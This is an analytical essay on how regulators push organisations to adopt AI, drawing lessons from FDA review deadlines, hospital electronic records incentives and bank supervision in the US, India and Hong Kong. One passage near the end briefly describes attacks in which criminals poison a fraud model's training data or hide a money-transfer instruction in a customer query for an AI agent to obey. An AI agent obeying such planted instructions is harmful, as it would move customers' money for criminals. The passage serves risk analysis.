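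The time it took for problems to emerge matters at least as much for AI. In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. A bank or hospital would probably have replaced its AI model several times in that period, so a fault that a hurried check missed might never appear in the checked version's record. But some faults can show up much faster in software than in drugs, if the organisation logs each decision and learns its outcome. Fraud that a model missed may be discovered within weeks, but a subtle bias in lending may take as long to notice as a drug's side effects.

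### Rushing without a deadline

Drug approvals can bunch up even without formal penalties for delay. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.6 percent of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, compared with about 8.3 percent if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these dates was an official deadline. Cohen and colleagues think regulators were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

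Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more reported side effects, including more hospitalisations and deaths. The pattern was strongest in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December. Cohen and colleagues suggest that because people can see the number of approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear, a regulator that has approved few drugs that year has reason to approve more. They found no sign that companies had timed their applications to reach reviewers in December, or that drugs approved in December were more novel. But the number of reported side effects also depends on how many people take a drug and how many of them report problems.

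According to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the FDA replied that almost 40 percent of its approvals had come in December from the 1980s until the 1992 law. Approvals had been spread more evenly since, and December's share of wholly new drugs was down to about 12 percent. The formal deadlines may therefore have reduced the agency-wide rush at the end of the year while creating a separate rush before each drug's own deadline.

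If a supervisor or head office measures AI adoption by counting the systems in use on 31 December, every project team in an organisation will want its final checks in the same few weeks, from the same few validators. Setting each project's deadline from the date it is ready for review would spread that work, even if no project got more time. Bunching is probably the finding about drug reviews that transfers most easily to AI, since it doesn't depend on anything peculiar to medicine. Cohen and colleagues cite similar surges in sales, patent approvals, court decisions and government spending.

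### The benefit of faster drugs

We can't judge whether the 1992 law was a mistake by comparing drugs that were reviewed in a hurry with drugs that weren't. All 337 drugs in Carpenter's safety comparison were reviewed under deadlines, and many reached patients sooner than they would have under the old system. Any judgment of the law also has to count the harm caused by delay.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, proposed a method for weighing the benefits of faster access to drugs against the harm from unsafe ones. A working version, *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), estimates that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, and that drugs later withdrawn from the market caused the loss of at most about 56,000. Philipson and colleagues intended the second figure to be far too high. It includes the harm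 from every safety withdrawal among drugs submitted under the law, even drugs that a slower FDA would also have approved, and it assumes that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

The gap between benefit and harm looks narrower when both are measured in dollars. Philipson and Sun put the gain from faster reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. If the lowest gain and the highest cost were both correct, the benefit would exceed the harm by only $1.4 billion.

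The supposed maximum also depends on how many deaths the calculation counts from the withdrawn drugs. If each patient who died lost 16 years of life, about 3,500 deaths would account for all 56,000 life-years. Vioxx, a painkiller approved in 1999, may have killed many more people than that before its maker withdrew it in 2004. Epidemiologists estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States, a large share of them fatal. That estimate has critics, and nobody knows whether the FDA would have refused Vioxx with more time. Still, a single widely used drug can reverse a calculation that seems to favour speed by more than three to one.

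The same could happen with AI. A typical hurried deployment may do more good than harm, while most of the total harm comes from one faulty system that thousands of organisations use. An estimate based on the average deployment would not include that harm until the failure had happened.

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed approvals cause 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they point out that rushing could still improve welfare overall if regulators were otherwise too strict. That wouldn't justify applying looser standards only to the drugs that reviewers happen to reach in December.

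Some of the benefit that Philipson and colleagues measured may also have come from the extra reviewers the fees paid for, rather than from the deadlines. An authority that wants the benefits of faster AI adoption could likewise pay for more people to test systems. A delay penalty without that funding would copy only the 1992 law's deadlines, which were its less attractive part.

### Paying hospitals to go digital

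The second precedent began in 2009 with the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH). Many American hospitals and doctors still kept records on paper, and HITECH offered them payments if they adopted certified electronic records and met official requirements for "meaningful use". In 2015, Medicare began cutting payments to those who did not comply. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the programme one of "financial carrots and sticks" (*DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks*, 2017). A payment for adopting electronic records and an equal fine for not adopting them give a hospital the same incentive, but the payment leaves it with more money to spend on adopting them well.

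Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured the response by comparing 4,268 hospitals eligible for the payments with 851 that were not, from 2008 to 2015. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), the yearly rise in adoption went from 3.2 percent before the payments to 14.2 percent afterwards among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 percent among the others. If the eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up by the same amount as the rest, the programme added about 8 percentage points a year.

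That assumption is questionable. The payments went to acute-care hospitals, which may have been readier than other hospitals to go digital once the technology improved. But a gap this large is hard to explain without the money. By then the government had paid these hospitals about $21 billion, and Adler-Milstein thought it too early to say whether that was good value. The cuts began only in the last year of the data, so the result is mainly evidence about the rewards. Organisations would probably respond to money for AI too, but these figures don't measure the effect of fines.

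### Checks that missed dangerous prescriptions

One purpose of electronic records was to stop dangerous prescriptions. When a doctor orders a drug to which the patient is allergic, for example, the software should warn the doctor or block the order. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) uses ten years of results from a test of how often this works. Hospital staff enter fictitious patients into their own live system and then order drugs that would harm them. Almost all these orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. Staff also enter a few harmless orders to catch systems that warn about every order. The score is the share of dangerous orders that trigger a warning.

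Between 2009 and 2018, 2,314 hospitals took the test at least once. Their average scores rose, but slowly:

| Type of check | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All checks | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks, such as allergies and single doses | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks, such as laboratory results and daily doses | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's allergies | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

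After a decade in which most hospitals went digital, the software still missed about a third of the dangerous orders in the test, and two thirds of those that conflicted with the patient's diagnosis. The true national figures may have been worse, because hospitals that cared about safety were probably more likely to volunteer for the test. The number of hospitals taking it also grew from 157 to 1,812, so the results for the two years come from rather different groups.

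Paper gives no automatic warnings, so a system that catches two thirds of dangerous orders may be a great improvement if doctors and pharmacists stay as careful as before. These results don't show that electronic records made prescribing more dangerous. Classen and colleagues worry, though, that some hospitals were leaving certain checks to pharmacists, and note that pharmacists had also missed many of the real cases on which the test was based. The scores show that adoption figures are a poor measure of how well patients were protected, because two hospitals counted equally as adopters even if one system caught nearly every dangerous order and the other missed half.

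The supplier accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in scores, and adding hospital features such as size and location raised this to just under 15 percent. Every leading product achieved a perfect score in at least one hospital. Much therefore seems to depend on how a hospital sets up and maintains its software.

This finding applies well to AI tools that an organisation connects to its own data and adjusts to its own procedures. A hospital would learn little from the model's approval about whether its own installation worked. The cheapest remedy is to test each installation in place. Hospitals have shown that this is practical, and *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (2026) reports that almost 3,000 of them took the prescription test in 2024. The test's exact design would be harder to copy for AI that writes free text, which can fail in more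 ways than by omitting a warning and may give a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

### Software made to pass the test

HITECH tried to ensure that the government paid only for software that worked. Suppliers had to state that their products met official criteria and then pass a test by an accredited independent body. One of the largest suppliers cheated, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*.

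The company, eClinicalWorks, needed to show that its software could find standard codes for drugs. The rules required the software to be able to retrieve any code from the full database. The government alleged that it couldn't, and that the company got it through the test by typing in the 16 codes used in the test. The government also alleged that in some situations the software did not reliably check for drug interactions or record orders for scans, and that its log of users' actions was inaccurate.

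Doctors and hospitals had claimed federal incentive payments for using the software, so the government alleged that the supplier had caused false claims. In 2017, eClinicalWorks and some of its staff settled for $155 million. The settlement also covered allegations that customers received kickbacks for promoting the product, and it did not establish liability. The company had to let an outside organisation examine its quality control for five years, warn customers promptly of safety problems and help those who wanted to move to another supplier.

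Under HITECH, customers needed certified software to collect their payments, so suppliers had a strong reason to pass certification quickly and a weaker one to build everything the certificate was supposed to guarantee. We can't tell from one case how common cheating was. But it is not reassuring that the certifying body passed this product, and that the cheating was exposed through a lawsuit by a software technician who had worked for New York City's government.

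AI suppliers would be at least as tempted if payments or exemptions depended on passing a fixed test. A supplier could train a model on the questions, or on very similar ones, without typing in any answers, and might even do so by accident. Typing in the 16 codes would not have been enough to pass if the questions had been secret and had changed from one test to the next. Such questions would also make it harder to train an AI model to the test, but they would not reveal faults that appear only after a customer has installed the system.

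### Deaths in hospitals that went digital

The prescription test measures whether software gives the right warning, but it doesn't measure survival, which is what patients care about. *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality* (Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein, 2018) compared hospitals' use of electronic records between 2008 and 2013 with the share of patients who died within 30 days. The data covered 3,249 hospitals and patients aged 65 or over with any of 15 common conditions, according to UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018).

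The study divided the records into functions, the separate things the software could do. Each function a hospital had at the start was associated with a death rate 0.11 percentage points higher. As those functions matured, the rate fell by 0.09 points per function per year. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

MDLinx's *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates* reports that the average hospital had 5.7 functions at the start and 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions. That works out to its existing functions being associated with about 0.63 more deaths per 100 admissions at first, and about 0.51 fewer with each passing year. At that rate, the initial disadvantage would disappear after about 15 months.

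The evidence that new technology at first raises patients' death rates is weaker than the evidence that it later lowers them. The higher death rate was associated with functions that hospitals already had in 2008, before HITECH existed. The hospitals that were more digital at the time, many of them large or teaching hospitals, may have differed from the others in ways the study could not fully adjust for. The functions that hospitals added during the study, when HITECH was encouraging them to do so, were associated with lower death rates. This fits the view that the pressure to adopt did good but doesn't prove it, because a hospital that was adding software may have been improving its care in other ways at the same time.

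The gains came mainly in small and non-teaching hospitals. The researchers suspect that large teaching hospitals were already working on quality and had less room to improve, while the new records may have led small hospitals to start a wider effort to improve. If so, the organisations that most needed a push to adopt also gained the most from adopting, and the same may be true of small hospitals and banks that have been slow to use AI. If they are slow because they lack money or expert staff, a penalty is a poor way to speed them up, since it takes some of the money they need to catch up.

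How much of the later improvement carries over to AI depends on how often the tools change. Hospital staff had years to learn the same functions, find their weaknesses and adapt their work to them. Staff who use an AI tool can learn in the same way if its behaviour stays roughly constant. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, some of that experience may no longer apply, and a target for fielding the newest model could keep staff permanently at a first-year level of experience.

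## How bank supervisors press for adoption

The American health laws tied money to deadlines, while bank supervisors have promoted AI with gentler methods, mainly public remarks, promises of leniency and requests for plans. But a supervisor inspects the same bank year after year and can restrict its business, so bankers act on hints that other executives might ignore.

### Remarks in Washington

The US Treasury Secretary called failure to adopt AI "its own risk" at the launch of four roundtables on AI in finance, which ran from March to May 2026. The office of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which brings federal regulators together to watch for threats to the whole financial system, helped organise the roundtables.

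When the Treasury announced its Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, said that the financial system becomes less efficient and less secure when institutions "cannot deploy" tools that improve fraud detection, lending and resilience. In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), she added that regulation built for another era can make firms reluctant to innovate, and that this reluctance "can become a source of financial stability risk".

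Both statements blame the delay more on regulation than on timid bankers, so the pressure falls first on examiners and rule-writers. An examiner who asks a bank for another round of validation may now be accused of endangering financial stability. The FDA's deadlines also put pressure on the people who check, but the pressure here has no date or sum of money attached.

The roundtable guests, who came from banks, asset managers, insurers and technology firms as well as regulators, went further than the officials. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the first meeting, participants said that a firm's failure to adopt AI could itself threaten financial stability, and that examiners should "encourage, rather than accept, innovation". At the last meeting, according to another Treasury *READOUT* (2026), some asked supervisors to treat effective use of AI as reducing a firm's risk.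 Participants also wanted AI to face no stricter expectations than people do.

These requests came from an audience that included many firms that stood to gain from lighter rules or from selling AI. Their comparison with people still merits consideration, because requiring a fraud model to be nearly perfect makes no sense if the staff it would replace miss a third of the fraud. But a faulty model repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas mistakes vary from one employee to another. The Reserve Bank of India's committee warned that automation reduces human error but can "exponentially amplify faults across high-volume transactions". An AI system with the same average error rate as a human team may therefore need more safeguards, especially a quick way to stop it.

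Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, was more cautious at the third roundtable and spoke of balancing the risks and benefits of adoption. In the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that meeting, several firms also complain that suppliers may start using AI without telling them. A bank can therefore be counted as using AI without having decided to adopt it.

### India's "AI inertia"

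The Reserve Bank of India announced plans for its committee in December 2024, and the committee reported the following August. Its eight members included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India, but nobody listed as representing borrowers or depositors. They described "AI inertia" as a threat to competitiveness, efficiency and access to finance. They argued that a bank's reluctance to use AI could be a significant risk because AI is "often the only effective way to counter" criminals who use it. Reluctance could also leave poor and rural customers without loans that new methods of judging creditworthiness might make possible.

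The committee also adopted seven guiding principles, which it calls *sutras*. The third, "Innovation over Restraint", ends with the sentence "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Read literally, this principle is only a tie-breaker. Under it, a bank that is exactly at its deployment threshold should go ahead, which hardly changes anything. It covers only "responsible" innovation, which the committee describes as aiming to maximise overall benefit while reducing potential harm. Other principles protect customers' trust, people's right to override AI, and the safety of the systems. The committee calls the seven principles an "interconnected whole" and does not rank this one above the rest. But managers may remember only the title, which leaves out these conditions.

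Two of the committee's recommendations would do more to change behaviour. One is that regulators should lower compliance expectations for AI that brings financial services to people who lack them, as far as they can while keeping basic safeguards. The committee had in mind loans under 100,000 rupees (about $1,200), and said that current expectations about validating AI models could deter lenders. It compared the idea to the simplified identity checks India allows for small bank accounts.

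In its summary, the committee says this tolerance is for "low-risk" AI. But elsewhere in the report, its suggested classification puts decisions about whom to lend to in the high-risk group. A small loan limits what the lender can lose, but it may matter a great deal to the borrower. A model that wrongly rejects people from one district could shut thousands of them out of formal credit, even though each refusal would look minor in the lender's accounts. The committee does want these lenders to explain their decisions well enough to rule out discrimination, and to face clear limits on predatory lending and hidden charges. But to show that it does not discriminate, a lender would probably need much of the validation that the committee proposes to relax.

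Under the other recommendation, the supervisor would let a bank correct a first failure without the full range of supervisory action, provided the bank had been reporting incidents, commissioning independent audits and having people attack its systems to find weaknesses. The bank would still have to compensate customers in full. Repeated breaches, gross negligence or a failure to fix known problems would end this leniency.

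The threshold formula shows when such leniency makes sense. Suppose again that a sound system brings a benefit of 1 and a failure does harm of 19. A bank that compensates customers in full and also expects a supervisory penalty of 6 will deploy only if the chance of failure is below 1/26, or 3.8 percent. Removing the penalty restores the correct threshold of 5 percent. But if customers recover only half their losses, the threshold is already too high at 6.1 percent, and removing the penalty raises it to 9.5 percent. Leniency therefore looks safer for a payment system that misdirects money than for a lending model, because people who never learn that a faulty model refused them a loan cannot claim compensation.

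The conditions attached to the leniency are its best feature, because a bank that dropped its audits to save time would lose its protection from penalties. This gives the bank a reason to keep at least those parts of its safety margin.

The committee also suggested that the central bank set aside 50 billion rupees, about $600 million, for shared data and computing, and consider another 10 billion rupees a year for five years. Small lenders could then rent computing power cheaply and adapt models that others had built. The proposal assumes that adoption is slow because lenders lack resources. But the committee itself notes, in general terms, that many institutions using similar models may all react in the same way and make a crisis worse. A fault in a widely shared model would reach many lenders at once, and no single lender would consider that wider damage when deciding whether to deploy.

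All of this is advice to the central bank and other regulators, and the committee gave both of the lenient recommendations a medium-term timetable.

### Credit in enforcement cases

The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, or FinCEN, administers the main American law against money laundering. In April 2026 it proposed that, when deciding whether to take action against a bank, it would consider how well the bank uses AI.

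Under the proposed rule (FinCEN, 2026), FinCEN's director would consider a bank's record before taking an enforcement action or a significant supervisory action. Where appropriate for a bank of that size and type, the director would consider whether it has given law enforcement useful information or done innovative work with "demonstrable outputs" that show its controls are effective. "Effective use of artificial intelligence" is one of the examples. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes this as an incentive.

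FinCEN would not require AI. It acknowledges that new technology may not suit every institution, particularly smaller ones, and its director could consider that a bank with low-risk customers has little to contribute. It also promises that responsible experiments will not by themselves expose a bank to more enforcement risk. That promise corrects a bias if compliance officers have been avoiding better tools for fear that examiners will punish anything new.

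The credit goes beyond that promise. If two banks commit the same violation and one receives milder treatment because it uses AI well, the other in effect pays a penalty for not doing so. That penalty may be small. Suppose a bank expects a 2 percent chance each year of a $125 million fine, and using AI effectively would reduce the fine by a fifth. The credit is then worth $500,000 a year, which seems too little to make a large bank rebuild its monitoring. It could matter much more to a bank that knows it has problems and expects an investigation. That bank would have a reason to install AI quickly, although its weak controls might make it poorly suited to a rushed installation.

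A lot depends on what examiners accept as proof that a tool is effective. The proposed rule calls for outputs that demonstrate effectiveness. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the test more loosely, as whether a bank "is employing innovative tools such as artificial intelligence" that demonstrate effectiveness. An examiner can confirm in an afternoon that a bank owns a tool, but may need months to find out whether it catches more criminals. If examiners accepted ownership as proof, banks would get the credit for adopting a tool whether or not it worked. This would be one way to produce the "paper programs" that FinCEN says it does not want, which meet the requirements only on their face.

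Under another part of the proposal, a bank that has properly designed its anti-money-laundering controls would face enforcement only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry them out. This may affect more decisions than the credit does. Banks would have less to fear from minor failures, whether or not AI causes them. If a model stopped detecting a whole class of crime, that would presumably still count as a systemic failure. FinCEN also sympathises with complaints that the usual guidance on checking models is too burdensome for these systems, so the proposal might both reward banks for using AI and reduce how much they check it.

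The credit could also influence other supervisors. Banking agencies that use powers delegated by FinCEN would normally have to give its director 30 days' notice before a significant action, and the director would apply the same considerations when reviewing it. Three of these agencies proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve followed on 7 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

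That law firm newsletter still described the agencies' rules as proposals on 26 October 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026) had earlier explained that FinCEN would allow 12 months for implementation after issuing a final rule. If FinCEN keeps that period, the new rule will not apply to banks before late 2027. A 2020 law already aimed, among other things, to encourage financial institutions to adopt new technology against money laundering.

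### Hong Kong's required plans

Hong Kong's supervisor, the HKMA, has gone furthest in practice because it has placed requirements on banks. In a September 2024 letter, it asked them for feasibility studies and plans on using AI to monitor money laundering and terrorist financing. Banks had to give this use of AI "due consideration" and base their plans on their studies' findings.

The letter describes no alternative to the implementation plan for a bank that decides against AI after its study. Such a bank could presumably submit a plan to do very little or to start much later, but it would still be submitting an implementation plan.

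Along with the demand, the HKMA promised a dedicated team and an outside consultant to answer technical questions, and a forum where banks could learn from others already using AI. It also asked banks to allow for practical obstacles such as the quality of their data.

The HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (June 2026) is more urgent in tone. "Standing still is not an option," writes Raymond Chan, who signed the earlier letter. He warns that banks that do not adapt will be "overwhelmed by threats". The HKMA is now tracking how each bank carries out its plan, and expects boards and senior managers to show progress over the next 24 months.

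The priorities for those 24 months include better detection with fewer needless alerts, clear responsibility for AI, a move away from fixed rules and more sharing of information. The HKMA wants evidence of results and says that having AI tools is not enough. It holds boards responsible for explaining and validating their models, and tolerates experiments only "within well-defined guardrails". At an industry workshop in November 2025, where banks presented the results of their studies, industry leaders' main message was to avoid adopting AI for its own sake.

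But the pressure continues after a bank has adopted some AI. The HKMA reports that most Hong Kong banks use AI in risk or compliance work, though few say it supports decisions as well as speeding up paperwork, and fewer than a third of financial institutions have fully integrated arrangements for governing their models. Still fewer banks use AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, in the core work of detecting crime. The HKMA plans to focus on such agents in future, and asks of them, "why is it not yet being deployed as a supervised co-pilot"? A bank may soon have to explain why it doesn't use agents in one part of its monitoring, even if it has just justified using machine learning in another.

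### Who has to justify the decision

Before the 2024 letter, a compliance manager had to persuade the bank that replacing a rule-based system with AI was worth the cost and risk, but did not have to justify keeping the old system. A required plan gradually shifts the burden of justification to managers who want to keep the old system.

The bank first studies how the two methods compare. If it then keeps the old one, it has made a dated, documented decision, and the record may well describe the criminals whom the old system misses. The supervisor wrote in its letter that AI systems have proved "more effective and efficient" than conventional ones, so a bank that disagrees has to explain why its own case is different.

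The directors then sign the document that turns AI down. If criminals later move money through the bank, investigators can find the directors' names on it. If the bank had adopted AI and it had missed the same criminals, the directors would still be responsible, but they would have a better excuse because they had followed their supervisor's advice.

The plan also contains dates, so a validator who wants three more months of testing is asking the bank to depart from a schedule that its board has approved and its supervisor is tracking. Because the supervisor has every large bank's plan, it can see which bank is slowest.

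None of these steps involves a fine, but together they can amount to a delay penalty. Suppose the directors see a 10 percent chance of a money-laundering scandal under the old system, and expect 5 extra units of blame if it happens after they declined AI. The expected extra blame is then 0.5 units. With the usual benefit of 1 and harm of 19, their threshold rises from 5 percent to 1.5/20, or 7.5 percent. If the supervisor's encouragement also reduces the blame they expect for a failed AI system, so that they feel only 16 of the 19 units of harm, the threshold reaches 1.5/17, or 8.8 percent.

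The old arrangement may have been wrong, however. Nobody chose the rule-based system after a fair comparison with machine learning, which in many cases was not available when the bank installed it. A director who has never had to defend it may be tolerating a higher failure rate than any new system would be allowed. Making the bank compare the two is reasonable, and the comparison could reveal good grounds for waiting, such as unreliable data. But the HKMA's later requests favor adoption. It asks for a plan to implement AI and then for progress on it, but the letter contains no request for directors to say in advance which test results would make them postpone or abandon the plan.

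### What four banks achieved

The best evidence that Hong Kong's banks needed pressure to adopt AI would be that it works much better than what they had. The HKMA presents four cases, without naming the banks.

A global bank that monitors more than a billion transactions a month cut false alarms by 60 percent, found two to four times as much suspicious activity and roughly halved its investigation time. A digital bank compares the photographs people submit when opening accounts remotely. It found more than 200 accounts whose photographs had similar backgrounds, such as the same furniture or the same moving vehicle, which suggested that one gang was responsible for them. The digital bank's detection of "mule" accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money, rose by 30 percent.

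These large improvements make it plausible that delay does serious harm. The global bank also kept much of its safety margin, because it had to show several regulators that the new system would detect crime at least as well as the old one. A third bank, a regional one, still runs its older monitoring alongside the new model, so it has something to fall back on.

But the HKMA chose these cases to illustrate successful adoption, so they don't show how often adoption fails. They also include little information about honest customers. At the fourth bank, a machine-learning model gave a high-risk rating to a group of customers whom the old rules had rated medium-risk. The HKMA puts this group at 42 percent of customers. The bank investigated 70 percent of the group and ended its relationship with 40 percent of "these customers", which might mean 40 percent of the group or 40 percent of those investigated.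 Either way, at least 60 percent of the group kept their accounts. Some extra suspicion may be justified to catch criminals, but closing an account doesn't prove that the customer was a criminal, and a small company that loses its account by mistake may be unable to pay its staff.

The cases also give little evidence that the required plans caused the adoption. The global bank began its trial in 2021 or 2022, well before the letter. The digital bank started after the deadline for plans, in June 2025, and had a first version in use within three months. But it gave much of the credit to the HKMA's testing facility. The facility helped it develop the idea and win money and support inside the bank, which may have contributed as much to the adoption as the plan did.

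### Criminals use AI too

The strongest argument for pressing banks to adopt AI is that the criminals who target them already use it. Officials in all three places make this argument. The Indian committee describes fraudsters who use AI to write convincing personal emails and imitate executives' voices, so that staff approve transfers they should have stopped. The HKMA worries about invented identities. Participants at the American roundtables said they needed AI to defend against attacks that use it.

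This argument is better than a general appeal to competitiveness because it explains why waiting gets riskier. A bank that delays better fraud detection may be less protected than it was last year even though its own system hasn't changed, whereas delaying a new chatbot leaves its service as it was. Rising payment volumes add to the problem. Transactions on Hong Kong's instant-payment system more than tripled in four years, and by the end of 2025 customers were opening 74 percent of new accounts remotely.

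In the threshold formula, more capable criminals raise *B*, the benefit of replacing the old system. If *B* rises from 1 to 3 while the harm of a failure stays at 19, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 3/22, or about 14 percent. A bank should then accept more risk of failure even without a penalty for delay. Adding a delay penalty because criminals are using AI would count the same danger twice, unless the bank bears too little of the harm from it.

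In money laundering it probably does, because the victims are usually not customers of the bank that receives the stolen money. The fourth Hong Kong bank fits this pattern, although one bank proves little. It already had strong systems for detecting payment fraud but was weaker at recognising shell companies and mule accounts.

The argument has limits even there, because AI gives attackers new targets as well as new tools. The Reserve Bank of India's committee explains that criminals can corrupt a fraud model's training data so that it treats their transactions as normal. They can also hide an instruction to transfer money inside an ordinary-looking customer query, which an AI agent might obey. If such attacks tripled the harm of a failure to 57 while the benefit also tripled to 3, the threshold would still be 5 percent (3/60). Whether smarter criminals justify a faster release therefore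 depends on how well the new system withstands their attacks, which the bank has to test.

Some attacks that use AI can be stopped without it. If a criminal uses AI to imitate a director's voice and order a transfer, an employee can stop the fraud by calling the director back on a number already on file. Banks can also exchange information about suspicious accounts, as banks in Hong Kong do through a police-run platform. These measures may work better with AI, but a supervisor who looks only at the progress of a bank's AI plan might wrongly conclude that a bank improving them first is making no progress.

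A fraudster's pace is a poor guide for a bank. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages can succeed even if nearly all of them fail, and can release a clumsy new tool the day it is ready. A bank that blocks the wrong payments or closes the wrong accounts harms the people it is supposed to protect, so it has to test more than the fraudster does and will usually be somewhat behind.

The argument also has little bearing on AI unrelated to crime. It supports the Hong Kong letter, which covers only monitoring for money laundering and terrorist financing, much better than it supports the Indian committee's general warning about AI inertia or the US Treasury Secretary's remark about "productivity-enhancing technology". A lender that spends another six months testing a model for setting credit limits gives fraudsters no advantage.

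## What happened to model checks in banks

A lender that spends six months testing a credit model is doing roughly what American supervisors have long encouraged. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on *model risk management*, which is how a bank validates, monitors and challenges the models it relies on. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and less demanding. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

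### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered any method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. This included credit scores, as well as forecasts based on expert opinion if the result was a number. The agencies warned that a model might be wrong, or that a bank might use a sound model for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

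The agencies' main safeguard was "effective challenge", in which informed, objective people look for a model's faults and get them fixed. These challengers need the right incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and one without influence may find a serious fault and see the bank ignore it. The agencies also warned banks not to rely on a model's users to find its faults, because users rarely question results that favour them. A department that has to show progress on AI would have the same reason not to look closely for faults.

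Validators examined whether a model's design made sense, compared its estimates with what later happened, and kept monitoring it as markets and customers changed. Testing was supposed to include extreme inputs and unusual market conditions. Banks also kept an inventory of their models, which course slides by Osterrieder list among the framework's elements. Someone also needed the authority to restrict a model's use. The guidance therefore covered every part of a safety margin: evidence before release, checks during use, and the power to stop using a model.

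The guidance didn't guarantee that the checks would work. It was already in force in 2012, when JPMorgan traders modified a risk model so that it showed less risk. Osterrieder uses this case, the "London Whale" affair, as an example of misuse.

### What changed in April 2026

The main differences, many of them set out in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison, are these:

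| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | All, but mainly those with at least $1 billion in assets | Mainly those with more than $30 billion |
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, including those based on mathematical theory alone | Only "complex" methods; simple arithmetic and most fixed rules are out |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |
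| Independence of validators | Separation from developers, supported by pay and authority | Enough independence to be objective; rigour matters more than structure |
| Validation methods | Detailed, including checks of computer code and of staff overriding the model | The same three parts, with little detail |
| Banks that don't comply | Told that their policies "should" be consistent with the guidance | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

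The promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance with the guidance may change little legally. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supports it by citing the agencies' existing rules on guidance in general. The agencies can still act against violations of the law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk badly. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is clearer about this limit, promising only that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism.

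The practical effect could be larger. Orrick reports that the old guidance led banks to invest heavily in regular validation, documentation and separate teams. A validator who wanted another month could tell an impatient manager that the supervisor expected it. That argument is now much weaker, though the bank can still allow the extra month.

The agencies also accept that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use a model before finishing its validation. In that case, sound practice includes telling the relevant people about the model's limitations and considering controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. These conditions are sensible, but a manager could easily present a board-approved date for an AI project as an urgent business need.

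SR 26-2 still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including the usual machine-learning systems for detecting fraud or assessing borrowers. It excludes newer tools, such as customer chatbots and agents that investigate alerts. Most of the AI in the previous chapter's Hong Kong cases would still count as models under SR 26-2 if the banks were American.

### A smaller margin or a gap

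There is a good case for treating generative AI separately. A validator can compare a predicted default rate with the actual one, but there is no single correct version of a chatbot's letter to check it against. The supplier may also change the underlying model after the bank has tested it. The old definition required a quantitative estimate, so it arguably never covered many of these tools. In her speech to the third Treasury roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance "beyond its original purpose" and that new technologies might need a different approach.

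But the agencies removed the old guidance before they had anything to replace it. They also weakened the instruction for systems that the guidance doesn't cover. In 2011, they said that qualitative methods that didn't count as models should still be subject to "a rigorous control process". In 2026, they said that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for excluded tools. A bank choosing between a conventional fraud model and a generative agent for the same job therefore gets more detailed guidance on the conventional model, which is usually easier to test.

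A bank may keep testing its models after regulators stop expecting it to. In the earlier example, even a company that bore only half the harm of a failure benefited from testing first, until a delay penalty outweighed the benefit. But a company that believed it had to test would have tested despite the penalty. The old guidance therefore gave testing some protection from pressure to hurry. The agencies withdrew that guidance while the Treasury was warning about failure to adopt AI and FinCEN was proposing to give credit for using AI.

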